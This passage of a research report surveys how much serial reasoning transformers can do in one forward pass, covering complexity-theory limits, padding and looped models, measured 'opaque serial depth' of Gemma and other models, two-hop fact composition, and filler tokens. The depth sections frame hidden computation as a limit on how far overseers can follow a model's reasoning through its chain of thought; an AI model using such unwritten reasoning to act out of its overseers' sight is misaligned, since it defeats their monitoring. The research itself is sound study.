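so each doubling of the sequence cost about five more layers. Their theoretical construction takes four. Widening the hidden vectors helped much less. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width extended the sequence by only about seven permutations. The width result rests on just four widths, but it fits the theory, in which greater width is a very inefficient substitute for depth. Training therefore can find solutions whose depth grows about as slowly as the theory allows, at least for this task and with 100 million training sequences.

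### Rules with several premises

Many inferences need more than one premise at a time, as in "if A and B, then C". A rule with any number of premises and a single conclusion is called a Horn clause. The one-premise rules above are the simplest case.

Doubling is harder here because joined rules get longer. "A and B imply C" and "C and D imply E" combine into "A, B and D imply E", which has three premises, and further joining adds more. With 50 letters, there are only 2,500 possible rules with one premise, few enough to track. If any set of letters can serve as the premises, there are more than 10^16 possible rules.

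The obvious alternative is to keep a list of the letters proved so far. In each round, a machine applies every rule whose premises are all on the list, and adds the conclusions. Suppose that A and B hold, and the rules are

- A and B imply C,
- B and C imply D,
- C and D imply E,
- D and E imply F.

The first round adds only C, the second only D, and F appears in the fourth. In the worst case every round adds a single letter, so there can be almost as many rounds as letters. An ordinary computer can still finish in time proportional to the length of the rules. The difficulty is that much of the work can't start until earlier rounds are done.

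A shallower method for all such problems would have dramatic consequences, because Horn clauses can describe any circuit. Let each gate have two letters, one for "this gate puts out 1" and one for "this gate puts out 0". An AND gate *z* with inputs *x* and *y* then becomes three rules:

- *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 imply *z* is 1,
- *x* is 0 implies *z* is 0,
- *y* is 0 implies *z* is 0.

OR and NOT gates work similarly. Drawing all the conclusions from these rules gives the circuit's output. A general inference method with polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size could therefore evaluate every polynomial-size circuit, however deep, in polylogarithmic depth, and NC would equal P. In complexity theory terms, inference from Horn clauses is P-complete. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that, unless NC equals P, even transformers whose depth grows polylogarithmically cannot handle every case.

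This is the best theoretical support for the serial claim within logic, but it doesn't mean that every set of many-premise rules is hard. The hard cases reuse intermediate conclusions heavily. In the example, C helps to prove both D and E, and D helps to prove both E and F. A proof of F that derived C, D and E again each time they were needed would use A or B a total of eight times, and this number grows exponentially if the pattern continues. When proofs written out this way stay small, polylogarithmic depth is enough.

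Logical inference can also be hard mainly because of the total amount of work required, an obstacle that taking the steps in sequence would not remove. If rules may have conclusions such as "B or C", checking whether a set of statements is consistent becomes the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, for which nobody knows a method of polynomial size at any depth.

### What padding and repeated layers add

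A network that lacks the depth for a problem could be given more room or more running time, and in theory the two have quite different effects. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that receive filler tokens after the input, called padding. It proves that with a polynomial number of these tokens, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

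Their proof uses the fact that a type of logical formula about the positions in a text can express every problem in TC0. To check a formula that mentions *k* positions, the network uses *n*^*k* padding tokens, one for each way to choose the positions, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all the choices. Svete and colleagues explain that without padding, attention compares only pairs of positions, so the parallel work in a layer grows no faster than *n*². Padding removes that limit, but a fixed-depth network with padding still cannot solve problems outside TC0.

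A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that with polynomial padding and about log *n* repetitions, such a network can solve exactly the problems in TC1, with (log *n*)² repetitions those in TC2, and so on up to NC. *Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises the result by saying that padding expands the workspace and repetition adds sequential depth. The method for reachability uses *n*³ filler tokens for the midpoints and log *n* repetitions for the doubling. For Horn clauses, polylogarithmic repetition is still not enough for every case unless NC equals P, but if the number of repetitions could grow with the number of letters, each repetition could carry out a round of rule application.

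These results depend on idealised models of attention, so they may not fully apply to real transformers. Svete and colleagues varied the assumptions and found that the type of attention and the width of the vectors did not change what padded transformers can compute, as long as each position had enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Depth and numerical precision did matter. If precision stays constant as the text grows, the classes shrink to versions without majority gates, and at fixed depth such circuits cannot compute whether most of their inputs are 1. Real models use a constant number of bits, so the TC0 limit, if anything, overstates what they can compute on very long texts.

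### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction between parallel and serial work to machine learning as a whole. They propose that "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient" for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how systems change, and that progress on these requires more serial computation. They call a problem parallel if it is in NC (which they call TC and define using majority-gate circuits) and inherently serial otherwise, and they assume that some problems in P are inherently serial.

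One example from Liu and colleagues is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A table of eight entries determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and nobody knows a general way to find a distant row without computing the rows in between. Colliding billiard balls can also act as the logic gates of a computer, so predicting the motion of many bodies presents the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues extend the hypothesis to mathematical question answering, but this category is much less precisely defined, and the evidence from cellular automata and mechanics does not directly apply to it.

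In their discussion of video, a stored state can reduce the number of steps a model has to take at once. A model that keeps a record of where the objects are and how fast they move can advance them by one frame with little computation. If it loses track of an object that has gone behind another, it has to recompute all the motion since the last reliable observation. The total serial work is the same, but a model that has kept its record up to date has done most of it before the question is asked.

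Repeating a step many times does not guarantee serial depth. Diffusion models generate images or other data by removing noise in many small steps. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model stays in TC0 if the network inside it is in TC0, even with an unlimited number of sampling steps.

They state two limits to the hypothesis. It concerns the worst cases, so a parallel method may still solve most cases that occur in practice. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. Both limits matter for logic, since few of the puzzles a model is given may be like the circuits encoded above, although an approximate answer is less useful when the question is whether a conclusion strictly follows.

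Their definition also divides problems differently from the feedback claim, since a problem can need more than one forward pass without being inherently serial in their sense. Reachability counts as parallel because logarithmic depth is enough to solve it, but a single pass of fixed depth probably cannot solve it for inputs of every length.

### Measuring the depth of real models

The classes describe how depth grows but give no figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a measure that does. They are concerned with safety. People can read a model's chain of thought but not its hidden states, so it matters how long a computation the model can carry out without writing anything down. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest such computation between points that people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, these points are the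 tokens, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Their circuits work on numbers rather than bits. A single operation can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to one number. Adding *k* numbers takes ⌈log *k*⌉ operations in sequence, because the circuit adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output.

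They illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The last step in each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function, for a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds up the results (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
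3. The output unit multiplies four numbers (1) and adds up the results (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available language models, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
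| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds because the calculation starts from the network as its designers wrote it, and another circuit might compute the same outputs in fewer steps. Finding the shallowest such circuit is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives a bound of 5,728 for the smallest model, 28% higher than their hand calculation, because it misses ways to rearrange the operations.

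In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research (2026) lower the bound for the same model to 1,954. Their version of the measure counts any function of two 32-bit values as one operation, so a circuit can merge several operations into one and pack two 16-bit numbers into a single value. They also compute some of the normalisation, which rescales the hidden vectors, in parallel with other operations. Neither figure is the model's true depth, and figures from the two versions of the measure are not comparable.

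The figures also don't measure the number of inferences. Most layers of Gemma 3 1B contribute 169 operations each to the bound of 4,490: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 68 for normalisation before and after these two parts, and two for adding the results to the hidden state. Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers and rescaling vectors. *A Implies B* found that a Gemma 2 model used about a dozen layers to apply one rule. At nearly 180 operations per layer, as in most layers of Gemma 3 12B, one logical step would take roughly 2,000 operations. This conversion is rough because it combines figures from different models, and a network that joins rules could cover several hops in the same number of layers.

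Sheffield and colleagues report an extreme case in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers. These repetitions add 12,200 operations to the model's depth. Each run of the procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it cannot be doing any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their definition of depth.

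The measure is more useful for comparing models over time and across designs. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Larger models have therefore gained much more capacity for parallel work than for sequential work within a pass. Feeding hidden states back into the model would change this quickly, because depth would then grow with every step the model takes without writing any text.

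### Inputs of ordinary size

A proof that fixed-depth networks fail on long enough inputs does not establish the length at which they begin to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that transformers may easily solve the same problems when the inputs are small. For any maximum length, some network of fixed depth suffices, and their later formula gives the required depth for reachability. A transformer with 32 layers could handle inputs of up to 128 letters, and one with 80 layers could handle about 2.1 billion, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded.

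These figures are less reassuring because the construction needs so many filler tokens, about two million for 128 letters and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. A real model would run out of room for the tokens long before it ran out of layers, unless it used a method that needs less space. The formula also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), earlier experiments found that leading language models solved connectivity almost perfectly on small graphs, and that transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew. Either too few layers or a shortcut that works only on small graphs would produce this pattern.

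P-completeness likewise does not make a short derivation hard. A network that can carry out one round of rule application every few layers can finish a six-round derivation in a single pass, even if every rule has several premises. The theory predicts that the benefit of extra layers depends on the kind of rule. For a chain of one-premise rules, two more layers in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction double the number of letters the network can handle. For the hardest sets of many-premise rules, two more layers may add only a round or two. With enough filler tokens, 38 layers could carry out the ten rounds of doubling needed for a chain of a thousand rules. For many-premise rules, no known general method reduces a thousand rounds of rule application to anywhere near ten.

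## Combining known facts in an immediate answer

A question that takes two facts to answer is the simplest test of whether a language model can make dependent inferences within one forward pass. Identifying "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" takes one hop from the song to John Lennon and another from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he links the two facts, although his name does not appear in the question.

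The limits from complexity theory hardly matter when only two facts need combining. A model with 32 or 80 layers has room for two lookups, even if each takes a dozen layers, as applying one rule did in Gemma 2. Yet models that can recall each fact separately often fail to combine them when they must answer immediately. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

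### Memorised pairings and lucky guesses

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made two hops. Take the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first hop gives 1984, and the second gives the United States. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model could get this right without identifying the year. It may have read many documents that mention both Johansson and the United States, so that one name brings up the other. Or it may complete any sentence about a host country with "United States" because that is a common ending.

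Deleting part of the question exposes some of these cases. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, dropped a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "the spouse of the performer is" or "the spouse of *Imagine* is". A stricter approach is to choose questions whose starting entity and answer never appear together in the training text, so the model has had no chance to memorise the pair. Few older tests meet this standard. Yang and colleagues checked an earlier set of questions about celebrities against one public training corpus, and in 85% of them the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document.

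### Looking for the bridge inside the network

Another way to tell hops from shortcuts is to look for the bridge in the model's hidden states. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They first tested whether a description of Wonder increased the model's internal recall of him more than a description of someone else did. Then they increased that recall and tested whether the model made better use of its stored information about his mother. For some types of question they found evidence of both hops in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first hop. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

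Biran and colleagues worked out where in the network each hop happens. They took the hidden state at one word of the question and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continues the list by describing whatever the inserted state represents. If it writes "John Lennon", the state contained Lennon in a form the model can use.

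Biran and colleagues applied this to six models with between 32 and 80 layers. In questions the models answered correctly, the bridge was readable at the last word of its description (here "Imagine") in 46% to 75% of cases. The final answer was readable at the last word of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17. In between, attention carries information about the bridge to the last word of the prompt. They confirmed this partly by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time, which often made the model lose the right answer.

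This order may explain why a model can know both facts and still fail. A transformer seems to store a fact in particular layers, mostly in their feed-forward networks. If the layers that store Lennon's marriage come before the layer where the model identifies Lennon, the pass can no longer use them. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method called back-patching. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and let the pass continue from there. This produced the right answer to 32% to 66% of the questions that the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

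Those figures overstate how much a practical method would gain, because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and identifying that pair requires knowing the answer. Timing also doesn't explain all the failures. In four of the six models the bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Still, the rescued questions show that the missing fact was often available in layers the model had already used. Back-patching is a small, manual form of feedback, and in these cases a second run through the same layers was enough to produce the correct answer.

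### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model's answer may not depend on a bridge that can be read from its hidden state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They divided the model's activity into features, patterns they could label by what activates them, and traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using Texas as an intermediate result. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-hop path, so a single correct answer can come partly from inference and partly from a shortcut.

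*ADAG* (2026) reports similar interventions on the same question in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group of features labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from Austin to Texas, with a probability of 93%, as if the model had stopped after the first hop. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of Austin to 53% and raised Oklahoma's to 22%. Steering several unrelated groups left Austin at 94% or more.

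Longer questions fit this account less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied Biran and colleagues' method of reading hidden states to questions with two to four hops. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was first readable at the last word at about layer 4 on average, and the first bridge only at about layer 19. If the model looked up each fact in turn, the bridge should appear before the answer. The model may have associated the answer with the question before working out the bridges, or it may have found the bridges at positions or in forms that the method missed. Either way, we can't assume that each hop has its own block of layers.

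### Questions without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES test to measure how often models combine facts when shortcuts are unlikely. They kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they also excluded questions it could answer without the starting point, and replies that stated the bridge between the two facts. Their main measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly among those where it knows both facts separately.

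Results for the two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, depended almost entirely on the kind of bridge:

| Bridge | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The anthem of the country where a university is | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | The literature Nobel winner in a person's birth year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 test questions link two facts through a year, where scores are low, and only 166 link them through a country. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores for years, because the measure covers only facts the model has learned, and GPT-4o combined 92.8% of all pairs correctly when it could write a chain of thought. Among the 41 models in the study, size improved written reasoning much more than immediate answers.

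Yang and colleagues suspect that countries work better as the bridge between two facts because training texts more often present facts about countries together or already combined. A model may also attach a country to a university's name in its first few layers, leaving more layers for the second lookup. Their measurements on Mistral 7B fit both explanations, since the bridge was readable more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

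Shortcuts raised scores substantially, as the average was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without the filters. But they don't explain every success. OLMo 7B's training data is public and available in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the two ends of each question had never occurred in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point in training, and for 12 of these it had first learned the two separate facts. Even a small model can therefore learn to combine facts during ordinary training, though it rarely does.

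### Teaching a model new facts

Filtering can only make memorisation unlikely. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried to rule it out by inventing the facts. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the marriages and birthplaces of fictional people, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question, to teach the models what kind of answer to give. They then tested the models on another 243 pairs, whose two-hop questions were not in the training data.

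The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born. Balesni and colleagues could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the right city no higher probability than a random city from the test.

Facts stored in the wrong order can't alone explain accuracy this low. Two facts placed at random would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the first 12 layers on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge at layer 10 didn't help either, because what it learned about bridges in the training questions didn't carry over to new questions.

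Composition did work in three other settings. In one, both facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. In another, the facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated pairs, so the model didn't have to recall them from training.

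The strongest evidence comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had never seen the person connected with Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it combined some of the facts it knew, but far from all of them.

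Balesni and colleagues tentatively explain the failures by suggesting that the model learns Hay as an output when it learns whom Russ married, and as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Within one pass, the output of the first lookup has to serve as the input to the second, and the two representations may not match. A written chain of thought avoids the mismatch by turning Hay into a word that the model then reads. This explanation doesn't show why one real fact makes such a difference, which they found surprising. Perhaps ordinary training has shown the model Scala in so many contexts that it can use the name in either role.

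### Two, three and four hops

By late 2025 some models had become much better at this. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published results in January 2026 on a new set of questions about real facts. One two-hop question asks for the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death. The first step gives 86, and the second gives radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. The steps give 37, then Nebraska, then goldenrod.

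Greenblatt chose templates that link unrelated facts, so that few of the combinations are likely to occur in any text, and designed them so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The questions aren't hard for a model that can write its steps. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right, and it answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. The immediate answers were much worse:

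| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | Near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | Near chance |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | Near chance |

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 were raised by filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

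The choice of facts also matters. On two-hop questions using facts that Greenblatt expected to be easier to recall, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Newer models aren't always better at answering two-hop questions immediately, since the more recent Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the main set.

The Gemini scores are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. This set-up may have lowered the score. The service that ran the model may also have failed to report some reasoning, which would have raised the score. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate from this cause at a little under 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden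 reasoning. The model also did no better than chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped.

### Sums of facts and tables in the prompt

Greenblatt also compared questions whose facts must be recalled in sequence with questions whose facts can be recalled at the same time. To add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died, a model can recall 92 and 76 in the same layers but at different positions, and then add them. The researcher Leo Gao had predicted in January 2023 that models would continue to struggle with such questions if they could not write out their reasoning, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered the uranium and Euler question correctly in all 128 attempts.

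On a larger set of sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the prompt stated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% with filler. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, a lookup that can't start until the addition is done. Scores dropped to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two sets don't use exactly the same facts, but the drop is so large that most of it probably comes from the extra lookup.

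A further experiment with Opus 4.5 suggests that these models have enough layers for more than two or three dependent steps. Greenblatt put tables in the prompt that listed every possible value for each hop, such as the physics Nobel winner for each year, so that the model could match entries instead of remembering them. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

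The model therefore has enough layers for at least four dependent lookups of some kinds. Recalled facts are harder. The work of Biran and colleagues suggests that this is because a model can use a stored fact only in the layers that hold it, while attention can read a table in the prompt in many layers.

Models don't acquire this ability automatically, even for facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The researchers trained models of several designs with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. No design reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but adding 500 tokens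 of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. On this evidence, general training only begins to produce two-hop inference at that scale.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The first researchers to try filler tokens on language models found no gain. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on common question sets with and without filler. They also show that filler can help in principle, by training small transformers that did as well with a row of dots as with a chain of thought on certain tasks that a network can split into many independent checks. The networks learned to use the dots only after special training on examples of written reasoning whose parts could run in parallel.

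Later models benefit without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt tested immediate answers on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic with five to seven operations. The table compares the plain question with filler that counts up to 300 (100 for arithmetic) and with five copies of the question (ten for arithmetic):

| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeats | Arithmetic: plain | Filler | Repeats |
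|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to improve measurably, and it did so with repeats of the problem. Repeats generally work at least as well as filler, and they help some models that filler barely helps. Gains grow smoothly with the amount of extra text and then level off or reverse. Greenblatt estimates that repeats let models that can use them solve competition problems that take people about 1.3 times as long.

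The prompt said the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem", and this wording alone could have improved the answers by encouraging care. Greenblatt checked this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, the score was 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain question. When the prompt contained filler but described it as a distraction, the score was 51.1%. A row of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting, so the improvement came from the extra tokens and not the explanation.

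Leviathan, Kelman and Matias of Google Research also found that repeating the prompt improved results for all seven models they tested with reasoning off, according to MacCormick's *Summary of Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Their experiments are less informative about a single pass, because the models could apparently still write text before the answer.

### Why extra positions help when they add no layers

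Filler and repeats add parallel computation to a forward pass but no serial depth, as the theory of padding predicts. The answer position at layer 30 can read what a filler position computed by layer 29, but the filler position also needed 29 layers to compute it. Greenblatt makes the same point and adds that filler can still help with very serial problems.

Such a gain is possible if the model already had enough layers but used them badly. When Gemini 3 Pro goes from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions, for instance, the additional questions must have been solvable within its existing depth. More positions could let it recall several facts without crowding them into one vector, or try a lookup several times so that one attempt finishes early enough. Repeating the question also lets every word in the second copy draw on the whole question from the first layer. In the first copy of "the spouse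 of the performer of *Imagine*", the model processes "the spouse of" before it has read whose spouse is meant.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the hidden states at filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With no filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 attends directly to the question. With filler, most of that attention goes to the filler positions, which have already attended to the question. Filler placed before the question did not help, as we would expect, because a position cannot attend to later ones.

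Brauer and colleagues also converted the hidden states into words and numbers to see what they contained. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number was readable early in the filler and the second later. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

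To test whether the model used this information, the researchers took two questions that differed only in the fact to recall and copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from the first into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the second question, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, but the model also keeps relevant information elsewhere.

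Brauer and colleagues' most useful experiment for the feedback claim uses chains of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such problems from 31% to 61%, although each step depends on the one before. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual comparison on one task, but it is what we would expect if filler spreads a single pass over more positions without adding steps to it.

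Some of the gain from filler may not come from computation on the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the best kind depended on the task and on the number of examples in the prompt. On multiplication without examples, filler still helped when they blocked it from attending to anything before it. The filler then had no access to the question, so it must have changed something more general, such as how the answer position distributes its attention. A higher score with filler is therefore not enough to show hidden inference. The copying experiments of Brauer and colleagues are better evidence, for the models and tasks they cover.

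### More recent models

Baherwani and colleagues also tested 13 models on the kind of arithmetic Greenblatt used, with reasoning turned off. With counting tokens as filler, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, the largest gain in the study. DeepSeek V3.2 gained nothing on arithmetic but 7.3 points on four-digit multiplication, which shows that the effect depends on the task. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

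In Greenblatt's version of this test, GPT-4 scored 10.5%. OpenAI's current models are reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth, so if GPT-5.5 is similar and answered in one pass, most of its improvement must come from better use of the layers and from wider networks. It is uncertain whether GPT-5.5 did answer in one pass, because Baherwani and colleagues could not write the start of its replies, or Opus 4.6's, as they did for most other models. They warn that this may have biased which replies they counted. The test also covers only arithmetic with all the numbers in the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether GPT-5.5 could recall three or four facts in sequence.

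## Whether trained networks learn the rule or a shortcut

Outsiders don't know exactly what text GPT-5.5 or Claude learned from, so they can rarely tell which method produced an immediate answer. Researchers have more control when they train small networks from scratch on artificial problems. They choose every example, know the correct procedure, and can compare what a network could compute in one forward pass with what training leads it to compute.

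### A logic task that training failed to teach

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) chose a task they could prove a network was able to solve. For each problem in their collection, SimpleLogic, the network must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The facts are sentences such as "Alice is smart". Each rule, such as that anyone smart and cautious is sad, has one to three premises. A problem mentions 5 to 30 adjectives and requires up to six rounds of applying the rules.

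They then worked out weights by hand for BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google. The first layer puts the text into a convenient form. Each later layer carries out one round, finding the rules whose premises are already established and adding their conclusions. This version of BERT solved every problem of up to ten rounds, so the network was large enough for the task. This did not show whether training would find weights that work as well.

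If every possible problem had the same chance of selection, more than 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated more varied problems in two ways. The "rules first" method draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The "answers first" method decides which statements should be true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on one sample, for problems that need one, three, five and six rounds:

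| Training sample | Test sample | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both samples, so a network that had learned them would do about equally well on both. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem. BERT then scored 95.6% on six-round problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% on a slightly altered "answers first" sample whose problems had more alternative proofs.

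The network had learned statistical clues to the answer. Adding a rule may allow a new conclusion but can never invalidate an existing one, so a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the "rules first" sample, the right answer was yes for about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Rules with many premises are harder to satisfy, so longer rules make a no more likely. Clues are more predictive in combination. The answer was yes for 91% of problems with 15 facts, for 97.5% of those whose rules also had a certain average length, and for 99% if there were exactly 58 rules as well. These regularities come from logic rather than careless design, but their strength varies between samples, and a network that relies on them will fail when their strength changes.

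To confirm that BERT used the number of rules as a clue, Zhang and colleagues built a sample in which this number gave almost no information about the answer. On this sample, the original network's score on six-round problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on the balanced sample scored 68.1% on the "answers first" problems, compared with 57.3% for the original. But removing three clues at once would require generating at least 56 times as many problems as they kept, and nobody can list all the clues.

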